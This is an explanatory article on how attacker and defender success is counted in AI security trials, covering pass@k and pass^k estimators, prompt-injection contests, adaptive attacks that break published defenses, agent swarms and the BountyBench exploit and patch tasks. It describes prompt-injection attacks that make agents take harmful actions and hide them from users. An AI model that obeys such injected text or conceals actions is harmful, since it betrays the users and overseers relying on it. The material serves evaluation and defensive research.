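# How many tries the attacker gets: retry counts, pass@k and defender metrics in AI attack-defense trials

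## How attempts and successes are counted on each side

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets the model run commands, read the results and continue until it finishes a task or runs out of time. Researchers test agents both as attackers, which look for a way into a system, and as defenders, which repair the system or block the attack. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) observes that decisions about releasing the most capable models increasingly rest on benchmarks of cyber skill.

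Language models produce different output from run to run, so an agent that fails at a task may succeed on the next try. The evaluator therefore has to choose how many runs each side gets and how to turn a mix of successes and failures into one number. Attackers commonly get credit if any run works. Scoring varies more for defenders. Some evaluators give credit for a single patch, others for the share of attacks stopped, and the strictest only if no attacker got in. The same results can favor either side, depending on these choices.

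### A paired trial on one server

In a paired trial, an attacking agent and a defending agent work on the same target under the same conditions. The target might be a small server running a web application with several security flaws. The attacker gets only the server's network address and tries to break in. The defender has the administrator's password and tries to fix the flaws without taking the application down. Because the target is the same, a low score on either side can't be due to that side having a harder machine.

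Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 attack/defense CTF ("capture the flag") matches on the training platform Hack The Box. In each 15-minute match, two teams attacked each other's machines while protecting their own identical ones. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, all running on Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4. The attacking agents gained initial access (a shell, a logged-in session or the ability to run code on the opponent's machine) in 13 of the 46 team results (28.3%), and the defending agents patched at least one vulnerability in 25 (54.3%).

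The defenders' success rate is almost twice the attackers', but the two are not directly comparable because an attacker needed only one way in, while a defender got credit for closing one flaw even if others stayed open. Human operators also had to redirect the agents at times, so the rates do not describe fully autonomous agents.

Other researchers pair attacker and defender differently. Heldt and colleagues gave agents the same vulnerability twice, once to exploit and once to repair, so attacker and defender never faced each other. On 209 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) runs each scenario in a cyber range, a simulated network for attack exercises, once without a defending agent and once with one. The defender is measured by how much it reduces the attacker's success, so it needs no separate score.

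### Attempts, caps and success checks

An attempt is one independent run, submission or message by an agent toward a fixed goal. The attempt cap is the largest number of attempts that the evaluator allows on one task or target. The success check is the evidence the agent or the evaluator uses to determine that an attempt worked, such as a captured flag (a secret string planted on the target) or a passing test. Research groups use different terms. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, calls an attempt a "trial" and the logic that scores it a "grader".

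In the server example, the evaluator might plant a flag in the administrator's directory and allow ten attempts, each a fresh one-hour session. An agent that tries forty passwords in one session has made one attempt, though an evaluator who counted login requests would count forty. Balassone and colleagues likewise count each match as one attempt in their statistics, yet 15 minutes is long enough for an agent to fail at one exploit and try another. An agent can therefore retry many times even under a low attempt cap, and two studies with a cap of one may allow very different amounts of retrying.

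The evaluator also has to restore the server between attempts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that repeated runs can be treated as interchangeable only if earlier attempts leave the target unchanged. If the defender patches the server after the third of ten attempts, the last seven are made against a different server, so the pooled success rate doesn't measure the attacker's success against either version.

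### Three units for scoring a defense

Suppose the server has five known flaws and the defender closes four. The attacker then fails nine times and gets in on the tenth attempt through the flaw that is still open.

A defender that stops nine of ten attempts scores 90% when each attempt is counted separately. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for AI agents, defines the attack success rate as successful attacks divided by all attempts, so the defender's score is 100% minus that rate.

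If successes are counted per vulnerability, the defender closed four of five and scores 80%. This share is usually called coverage, and calculating it requires a full list of the flaws. Hack The Box does not supply such a list for its machines, so Balassone and colleagues could record that a team had patched something but not how much remained. A repair may also be less complete than it looks. In 92 of 524 test intervals that Heldt and colleagues examined, another exploit succeeded after the original one had stopped working. The defender was still working during some of those intervals, so the figure is not a failure rate for finished patches, but it does show that blocking a known exploit does not always remove the weakness.

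Counted per target, the defender scores zero. The attacker got in, and the server is lost.

All three scores are correct, but a reader who sees "90%", "80%" or "0%" without its unit cannot tell which score is being reported, or that all three could come from the same trials.

Attack success rates also differ in their denominators. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form of the rate as the share of goals for which any of up to K responses passes the check. *DUMA-Bench* uses the same name for a share of attempts. When Anthropic tested browser agents against prompt injection (instructions hidden in data that an AI agent reads, meant to make it act for the attacker), it gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment. But the 1.4% it reported for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, is a share of individual attacks, so readers can't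 tell from it in how many environments at least one of the 100 attempts succeeded.

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported two attack success rates for the later Claude Opus 4.8, based on ten tries in each of 129 web environments: the share of all tries that succeeded, and the share of environments in which at least one try succeeded. Most published results include only one of these rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on attack success rates that aren't meaningfully comparable.

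### pass@k and pass^k

The standard way to score several attempts together is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It comes from research on code generation. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) adopted it from earlier work to measure how often Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, could solve a problem when allowed repeated attempts. The measure requires a success check that can identify which attempt worked. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each, and the same model solved 70.2% with 100 attempts at each.

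An evaluator could estimate pass@k by making exactly k attempts per task and noting whether any worked, but that estimate jumps about from one experiment to the next. Chen and colleagues instead made more attempts than they needed (200 per problem, for values of k up to 100) and used all of them. With n attempts on a task, of which c succeeded, their estimator is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

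where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The denominator counts every possible group of k attempts out of the n on record. The numerator counts the groups that contain only failures. Their ratio is the chance of picking k failures, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the chance of picking at least one success. For a whole benchmark, the evaluator averages the result over all tasks.

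Suppose an attacking agent makes ten attempts on a server and three succeed. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three attempts from the ten, and C(7, 3) = 35 of them contain only failures. So pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 70.8%.

Chen and colleagues warn that estimating the chance of at least one success in three attempts directly from the observed success rate is biased. With an observed rate of 30%, this method gives 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%. Its estimates are too low on average because it in effect draws the three attempts with replacement, so it can pick the same failed attempt twice.

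If no attempt succeeded, the unbiased estimator returns zero for every k, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that this does not make the true probability zero. This matters most to defenders, because an attacker with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. Ten failed attempts are therefore weak evidence that a server is safe.

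The stricter measure is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for customer-service agents, where one good answer in eight is of little use to the other seven customers. Its estimator replaces the count of all-failure groups with the count of all-success groups:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For the same three successes in ten, only one of the 120 possible groups of three attempts consists entirely of successes, so pass^3 is 1/120, or 0.8%. Here the shortcut errs in the other direction, giving 0.3³, or 2.7%, which is more than three times the unbiased value. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark with 20 trials on each of 507 business tasks, gives both the shortcut formula and the unbiased one.

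At k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the plain success rate of 30%. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level. The drop in pass^k is often steep. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

Security researchers have borrowed both pass@k and pass^k. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) uses pass@k to measure the chance that at least one of k attacks succeeds, and *DUMA-Bench* uses pass^k to measure reliability over repeated trials.

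### Why the two sides' scores add up to 1

Either at least one of k attempts gets through, or the defender stops all k. There is no other possibility, and both cannot happen together. It follows that, on the same attempts,

attacker's pass@k + defender's chance of stopping all k = 1

This rule holds exactly for the estimators. If the attacker succeeds in three of ten attempts, the defender succeeds in the other seven. The defender's pass^3 is therefore C(7, 3)/C(10, 3) = 35/120, or 29.2%, which adds up to 100% with the attacker's pass@3 of 70.8%. Likewise, the attacker's pass^3 of 0.8% adds up to 100% with the defender's pass@3, the 99.2% chance that the defender stops at least one of three attempts.

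Ten runs on one server yield 70.8% for an attacker who needs one success, and 99.2% for a defender who needs only one block to get credit from the evaluator. The second figure is not an acceptable measure of safety. *CIPHER* (2026), a study of security flaws in AI-written cryptographic code, rejects pass@k for the defending side: "Attackers need one flaw; defenders need none." It instead reports the share of generated programs that contain at least one vulnerability.

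The identity holds whatever the skill of the two agents, and the attempts need not be independent, but both sides must be scored on the same attempts with the same success check. Published trials often break that condition. Balassone and colleagues define "complete defense" as patching a vulnerability, keeping services fully available and suffering no intrusion. Only 7 of 46 teams (15.2%) achieved this, and the attackers' success rate was 28.3%. More than half of the results fall in neither group. Those teams had no intrusion but had patched nothing or lost some availability, so a low defense score in such a trial does not imply a high attack score.

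The identity also underlies the one-success asymmetry, the claim that an attacker needs one success while a defender must stop every attempt. The claim is arithmetically correct, but how much it matters depends on k, which the identity does not determine.

### What a 5% chance becomes

If attempts are independent and each has the same probability p of success, the attacker's chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which yields about a 60% chance of at least one success in 90 attempts. The table shows the same calculation for a 5% chance per attempt, and its last column gives the share of attempts a defender must block to have a 90% probability of stopping all k.

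| Attempts (k) | Attacker succeeds at least once | Defender stops all k | Share of attempts the defender blocks | Block rate for a 90% chance of stopping all k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 14% | 86% | 95% | 96.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% | 95% | 98.95% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 95% | 99.89% |

As the attacker makes more attempts, the defender's block rate stays at 95%, but its chance of blocking every attempt falls from 95% to less than 1%. The attacker's chance of at least one success reaches 50% by the fourteenth attempt.

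The figure of 99.89% comes from solving b^100 = 0.9 for the block rate b. It allows about one success in 950 attempts. A defender who now blocks 95% of attempts would have to cut the attacker's chance of success per attempt by a factor of almost 50 to reach that rate.

When the product of k and p is small, the attacker's chance of success grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. *LaCache* (2026), a study of attacks on systems that store and reuse a language model's answers, compares the formula with a simulation. For an attack with a chance of about 0.4% per attempt, the formula predicts 4.1% at ten attempts and 19.0% at fifty, and the simulation gave 4.3% and 19.0%. This close fit is unsurprising because the simulation drew its attempts independently from a fixed pool, so it confirms the arithmetic but is little evidence of how real attackers behave.

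Real attempts are generally not independent, so the formula can be far off. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

### How 40% and 95% can describe one result

Suppose the attacking agent makes ten attempts on each of 100 copies of the server, matching the row for ten attempts. About 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed and 950 fail, so the defender blocks 95% of attempts. Some servers are breached more than once, so the 50 successes fall on about 40 different servers, and the attacker breaks into 40% of its targets. It is therefore correct to report both that the attacker scored 40% and that the defender scored 95%. The scores add up to more than 100% because the attacker's is a share of servers and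 the defender's is a share of attempts.

The gap remains even if the attacker stops at its first success on each server. The attacker then makes about 800 attempts, of which about 40 succeed, so the defender's block rate is still 95%.

Published results show the same spread. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) relays test figures in which a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and attackers with up to 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. From these results, a vendor could claim that the model resists 96.9% of attacks, and a critic could claim that one attacker in five gets through. The figure for Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0%. Comparing that with Sol's 20.0% is fair because the cap is the same. Comparing it with Sol's 3.1% mixes two caps, though Opus 5 still has the lower rate even with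 more attempts allowed against it.

### Four views on the right number of attempts

Some researchers would give the attacker many attempts because an attacker needs only one success. As Balassone and colleagues summarize the argument, attackers can tolerate a high failure rate and quickly rerun attacks that work only some of the time, so a single-attempt score understates the danger. Others want both roles to get the same number of attempts, so that the comparison reflects the agents rather than how many attempts each was allowed. Trials such as *BountyBench* (2025) have a suitable layout, with detection, exploitation and patching tasks on the same 40 bug bounties. Another proposal is to limit attempts by money and report the expected cost per success, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* insists must include the cost of failed attempts. Others object that failed attempts can give the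 attacker away. *LaCache* estimates that one attack would need about 164 attempts for an even chance of success, and remarks that so many would make the attacker far more visible to ordinary monitoring. Much of the disagreement is about whether repeated attempts are independent and what should count as a successful defense.

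## The case for giving the attacker many attempts

Attackers outside the laboratory have no cap on attempts. Someone who fails to get into a company's network on Monday can try again on Tuesday, and if failing has little consequence for the attacker, the company's main concern is whether any attempt ever works. On this view, a test with a low cap understates the risk. AI agents widen the gap between measured and actual risk, because each retry takes less effort and many can run at once.

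### The one-success claim before AI

Scholars of international relations have long studied the offense-defense balance, or whether a technology favors attack or defense. On land, a rule of thumb is that an invading force must be three times as large as the defending one. In cyber conflict, the common belief is that the attacker has the advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) cites a 2011 US Department of Defense publication and later academic work for this belief, and adds that scholars lean toward it but have not reached a consensus.

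Lohn collected nine arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one from this literature. The first offensive argument is that attackers need only one success. In Lohn's version, an attacker can repeat a campaign until it works. Each campaign has to get past every defense in its way, but one complete campaign is enough for many goals, and the attacker usually loses little when a campaign fails.

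The defensive list includes the seemingly opposite claim that attackers must penetrate all defenses, but both claims can be true. Suppose a network has five layers of defense and an attacker has a 50% chance of passing each. One campaign then has about a 3% chance of success, but if campaigns are independent, 100 of them give the attacker a 96% chance of at least one success.

Lohn also limits the claim. A failed attempt may alert the defender, which hurts the attacker's chances. An attacker with a deadline may run out of time, so a defender can get through a crisis by blocking a few attempts. And an attacker who wants to stay inside a network has to break in again each time the defender finds and removes them. The claim fits best when the attacker only wants to get in once and is in no hurry.

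With many attempts, a weaker attacker could beat a stronger defender. Lohn imagines a defending agent that closes a million weaknesses and an attacking agent that finds only a thousand. If any of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker has a way in. Lohn gives no probabilities, but if each of the attacker's finds has an independent 99.9% chance of being on the defender's list, the attacker has a 63% chance of holding at least one that is not. This result depends on the two agents searching independently. Lohn also considers the possibility that the stronger agent finds everything the weaker one finds, in which case extra attempts don't help the attacker.

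### What AI agents add

Lohn writes that if AI makes attacks faster or more numerous, defenders must raise their success rate just to keep the number of intrusions constant. A defender who blocks 95% of attempts must block 99.5% if attempts increase tenfold.

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) argued that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because of asymmetries between them, but that a coordinated effort could later tip the balance toward defenders. Balassone and colleagues, who dispute the short-term conclusion, list four asymmetries that writers on this side of the debate rely on: attackers need only one success, they can tolerate failure, repairs cost more and roll out more slowly (as in hospitals that are slow to patch), and defenders must keep systems reliable and available, which makes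 defense harder to scale.

An attacker needs only one working exploit and can tolerate failed attempts, and both facts bear directly on how many attempts a trial should allow. Slow repair matters too, since a flaw that stays open for weeks leaves time for more attempts. Balassone and colleagues counter that attack and defense came out near parity in their own matches. But a 15-minute match gives the attacker little time to benefit from retrying, so the result is weak evidence against that advantage.

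Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) make the economic version of the argument in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, a position paper proposing that defenders build attacking agents inside closed, audited cyber ranges and use what they learn to train defensive ones. The paper considers an attacker who wants money, has access to leading AI agents and is short mainly of human labor. Defenders have long relied on that shortage, because few attackers could afford to push through several layers of protection at every target. An agent that probes thousands of targets at almost no extra cost removes the constraint, so even a low success rate can be profitable.

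Zhuo and colleagues consider the objection that attackers need stealth and reliability, so they may avoid tools that fail often. They reply that phishing kits and exploit frameworks were also unreliable at first but still proved profitable at scale.

This argument is persuasive about the total number of attacks, but it doesn't quite support a high cap on attempts per target. Zhuo and colleagues describe an attacker who spreads attempts over many victims. At a success rate of 0.5%, one attempt at each of 10,000 targets should yield about 50 breaches, and an evaluator can predict that from the single-attempt rate alone. A high cap per target represents an attacker who keeps trying to get into one particular company. In both cases the evaluator needs many attempts in total, because a few runs aren't enough to distinguish a 0.5% success rate from zero.

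### Testing a defense without a budget limit

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), who study attacks on machine-learning models, take a similar position in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They argue that a defense counts as tested only if the attacker adapts to it and the evaluator has not "artificially restricted" the attacker's computing budget. They take this standard from computer security and cryptography, where designers assume that the attacker knows how the system works and has ample computing power.

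Nasr and colleagues tuned attacks to each of 12 published defenses, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from a model. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing against fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of the four detection filters still let the attack through 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected subset of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in every one, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

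These 2025 results are for models of that time and don't isolate the effect of retries. Between the 2% test and the 96% test, the attacker got more attempts and began to learn from each failure. Either change could account for much of the increase.

What counts as an attempt matters even more for automated attacks. One standard attack that Nasr and colleagues mention sends the target 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries in all, to produce one short piece of attack text.

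Nasr and colleagues set out to test whether defenses work, and they acknowledge that they did not try to measure how hard each one is to break. In their view, a defense should not count as secure if an attacker can break it by running a cluster of processors for a day. They also think no experiment can prove a defense robust, because researchers can only try hard to break it and fail.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

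Public contests come closer than most tests to giving attackers unlimited attempts. Gray Swan (2025), a security company that runs such contests, reported 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models in a month-long event that spring. Its later contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, is the subject of Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

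Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models from 2025. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a graphical interface. In each, the agent had an ordinary task, such as checking a user's email, and the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. An attack succeeded if the agent took a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, also left no sign of it in its reply to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply.

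Each attempt was one chat, in which a participant tried an attack on one model in one scenario and saw the response. Participants then decided whether to submit the attack for judging. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, a success rate of 3.2% per chat or 12.8% per submission. The published rates are per chat, so an attack that worked but was never submitted counts as a failure.

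The exact total, 271,588, is the one to use, but other totals are in circulation. Dziemian and colleagues give "240K+" attempts in their introduction, although their abstract has 272,000. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives "more than 250,000". Dziemian and colleagues don't explain the 240K+ figure, which may be an early count that stayed in the text. It is consistent with the other totals, since 271,588 is more than 240,000.

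### Two headlines from one contest

The attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model was compromised at least once. Gray Swan's announcement, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), led with the second result, "No model was immune." CAISI reported that every model was compromised but that the models "differed sharply". The published summary of Zou's talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* shows the same contrast, giving attack success in Gray Swan's contests both as 100% and as one violation in every 25 chats.

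The number of scenarios each model lost at least once is more informative than either headline figure. Dziemian and colleagues counted these losses across 37 scenarios, after excluding four pilot scenarios. Opus 4.5 lost 13 (35.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost all 37.

The per-attempt rate doesn't predict this share. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in about 80% of its scenarios, more than twice the actual share. Participants did not spread their effort evenly, which explains some of the gap, but some scenarios were probably also much harder than others.

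Dziemian and colleagues warn that even a 0.5% attack success rate is dangerous because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. Few of those inputs are attacks, however. The participants also saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers rarely have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single injected message.

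The pattern of successes over the contest is better support for giving attackers many attempts. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no plateau. Against several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, they began to rise faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an approach that worked and reused it. A test capped at a few hundred attempts would have ended before that point.

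A rare success can also be very valuable. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they worked between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. An attacker who fails thousands of times against the strongest model may still find an attack that works on most of the others.

Still, a steady rise in total successes doesn't show how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once against a new target within k attempts, which is what pass@k measures, because the total includes repeated successes in scenarios the attacker had already beaten.

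### How success grows with attempts

Some developers publish attack success over multiple attempts in system cards, the safety-testing reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat compared the documents of four developers in 2026 and found that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave attack success at several attempt counts. OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google and Meta showed no results for multiple attempts.

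Google DeepMind researchers Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) have since published results at 150 and 320 attempts per scenario in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They had 16 attacking agents work together on each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes while they searched for a text that would make the target model use a tool unrelated to its task. Each agent could test 20 candidates, for a cap of 320 attempts per scenario. The researchers report a resistance rate after k attempts, which is the share of scenarios in which none of the first k attempts worked. The table converts their figures to attack success and sets them beside results from Anthropic's system cards.

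| Target | One attempt | Larger budgets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% at 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | Schneier on Security |
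| Gemini 3.8 Flash | not reported | 66% at 150, 90% at up to 320 | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not reported | 13% at 150, 34% at up to 320 | Kurakin and colleagues |

Rows from different sources come from different tests, so the table can't be used to rank Opus 5 against Argon. It does show that a single-attempt score is a poor guide to the breach rate after more attempts. Opus 4.6's breach rate in a graphical interface rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% within 200, while in a coding environment it was no higher after 200 attempts than after one.

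The swarm made faster progress against Argon as the search went on. It succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios in the first 150 attempts, and in 21 of the remaining 87 in the next 170 or so. With so few scenarios, the difference could be chance, but progress showed no sign of leveling off.

The attacking model's capability also mattered. In those runs, Argon was both the attacker and the defender. When Google's less capable Flash models attacked instead, Argon resisted all 150 attempts in all or nearly all scenarios. An evaluator who allows many attempts but uses a weak attacker can still understate the risk.

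### When every defense scores zero

If attackers get enough attempts, "broken at least once" doesn't separate good defenses from bad ones. All 13 models in the Arena failed by that standard. Opus 4.5, which was broken in 13 scenarios, gets the same grade as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was broken in 37. A customer can't use the result to choose between them, and a developer who makes attacks ten times less likely to succeed sees no improvement in the grade.

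Kurakin and colleagues found the same flattening. When the weakest of their Gemini attackers had 150 attempts, four of the target models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) resisted in 6% to 17% of scenarios. Against the strongest attacker with the full budget, all four resisted in 1%, so any differences between them no longer showed in the score.

Some defenses have held so far. Besides the coding result for Opus 4.6, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the situations the agent will meet, the true share in which attacks succeed could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. A defense that stops known attacks may also fail against new ones. Kurakin and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of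 the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's Arena had worked on recent Gemini models. Their swarm still beat Argon in a third of its scenarios, though the goals there were harmless actions, which a model may be less likely to refuse.

The objection is right about "broken at least once" as a score, but it isn't a reason to allow few attempts. At 15 attempts, the benchmark that Schneier on Security quotes still separates models clearly: 2.6% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, 5.9% for its Sonnet 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.8% for GPT-5.5. The effect of safeguards can also remain visible at much higher counts. VentureBeat reports that for Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, safeguards lowered the breach rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Recording only whether the system was ever breached would have hidden this improvement.

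### Reporting the whole curve

It is better to give the attacker many attempts and report the success rate at every count, because the ranking of two defenses can change with the number of attempts. For example, defense A might give every attempt on every target an independent 1% chance of success, while defense B stops all attacks on 95% of its targets and none on the other 5%. On average, the attacker's success rate against A rises from 1% of targets after one attempt to about 63% after 100, while the rate against B stays at 5%.

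| Attempts per target | Targets lost under A | Targets lost under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 15 | 14% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 5% |

Defense A looks five times safer than defense B when the attacker gets one attempt. The two are about equal at five attempts, and at 100 A loses more than twelve times as many targets as B. An evaluator who allows only one attempt would therefore recommend the wrong defense to anyone facing a persistent attacker, and one who reports only that both defenses failed somewhere would give no recommendation. The curve also shows that the defenses need different repairs. B needs someone to find and fix its few open targets, while A needs to lower the attacker's success rate on every target.

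Reporting the whole curve need not take more runs than reporting its last point. For independent runs, the pass@k estimator gives a value for every k up to n from one set of n runs. For an attacker that learns from earlier attempts, the evaluator can record the attempt on which it first succeeded against each target. Kurakin and colleagues defined their measure for any k, so the runs behind their two published points should be enough to plot the rest of the curve.

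The number of attempts a real attacker would get should determine which point on a curve is used to judge whether a system is safe enough to use. The curve doesn't show that number, and it may be higher than the number of attempts the evaluator paid for. Argon was still losing scenarios when the swarm's budget ran out.

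## The case for equal attempt counts

Some evaluators want to know whether an AI model is better at attack or defense, rather than predict what a real attacker, who may get thousands of attempts, will do. On this view, both roles should get the same model, targets and number of attempts, because unequal attempt limits can determine which role wins.

Suppose that on each independent attempt, a model has a 20% chance of exploiting a flaw and a 50% chance of patching it. The table shows how often it would succeed at least once under different attempt limits.

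| Attempts to exploit | Attempts to patch | Exploits the flaw | Patches the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 89% | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 20% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 49% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 89% | 99.9% |

The model looks better at attack than defense when it gets ten attempts to exploit and one to patch, but it is better at defense whenever both roles get the same number of attempts. The size of that lead depends on how many attempts are allowed. Balassone and colleagues also ran both roles on one model under identical conditions.

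### Three tasks on the same 40 bugs

*BountyBench* applies the principle to real software. It covers 25 open-source projects and 40 bugs for which companies had paid bounties, or rewards to outsiders who report or fix flaws. The bounties ranged from $10 to $30,485. Each bug has three tasks: Detect, Exploit and Patch. In all three, the agent works in a Linux terminal with a copy of the project's code and access to any server or database the project needs.

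In a Detect task, the agent has to find a flaw without any hint about where it is, then submit a script that exploits it. The evaluator runs the script on the current version of the software and on copies in which the researchers have fixed a known flaw. The agent passes if the script works on the current version and fails on at least one fixed copy, which also identifies the flaw it found. It can also pass by disrupting something the researchers monitor, such as the server's uptime. An agent that finds a real flaw missing from the researchers' list may therefore get no credit, so Detect scores could be too low.

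In an Exploit task, the agent gets a report on one flaw and a verifier, a program that checks whether an exploit had the intended effect. One flaw, in the developer platform Lunary, let a user delete another user's project, and its verifier checks whether the project is gone. To pass, the exploit must satisfy the verifier on the current version and fail it on the fixed version.

In a Patch task, the agent gets details of the flaw and changes the code to remove it. The evaluator restarts the software with the new code and tests whether it still works, which rules out trivial solutions such as deleting the program. The evaluator then runs the researchers' own exploit, which must now fail.

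An attempt in this trial is one complete run that ends in a single submission. Every agent got up to three attempts per task, and the researchers stopped at the first success. They chose three because the runs were expensive. Spending still differed under the same limit. One agent's Detect runs cost about $123 in tokens, its Patch runs $45 and its Exploit runs $34.

### Scores within three attempts

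The researchers tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which have special tools for reading and editing files. They also tested custom agents they built themselves, which work by running ordinary terminal commands. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. "o3-high" means OpenAI's o3 model with reasoning effort set to high.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
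| Codex CLI, o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Custom agent, GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55% | 50% |
| Custom agent, o3-high | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |

Patch is best compared with Exploit, because in both the agent learns about the flaw in advance. Comparing Patch with Detect would make defense look much stronger, but only because the attacker alone would have to find the flaw.

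In *BountyBench*, the coding agents were much better at patching than at exploiting, while the custom agents were about equally good at both. The custom agents' score ranges widened as later versions of the paper added agents. The first version tested five agents and reported 40–67.5% for Exploit and 45–60% for Patch. With eight agents, the ranges were 37.5–67.5% and 35–60%. The final version, published at NeurIPS 2025, tested ten agents and reported 17.5–67.5% and 25–60%. The earlier results still stand, and the new low ends come from the two agents added last, which ran on Qwen3 235B A22B and Llama 4 Maverick.

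*BountyBench* has a less obvious discrepancy in its Exploit results for Codex CLI with o3-high. The headline score of 47.5% corresponds to 19 of 40 bugs, but the task-by-task results mark 24 as exploited, which would be 60%. The agent also solved 19 in an easier form of Detect, where it got the flaw's category and the title of the bug report, so someone may have copied the wrong total. By either count, the agent patched many more bugs than it exploited.

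### What equal counts leave unequal

In the table, whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet does better at attack or defense depends on the agent it runs in. With the same bugs and cap, it patched 87.5% of the bugs and exploited 57.5% in Claude Code, but patched 60% and exploited 67.5% in the custom agent. The researchers suggest that the coding agents' editing tools help with patches but do little for exploits. The coding agents also had no limit on how long they could work within an attempt, while a custom agent had to stop after 50 calls to its model. A model's better results on defense may therefore be due to the software around it.

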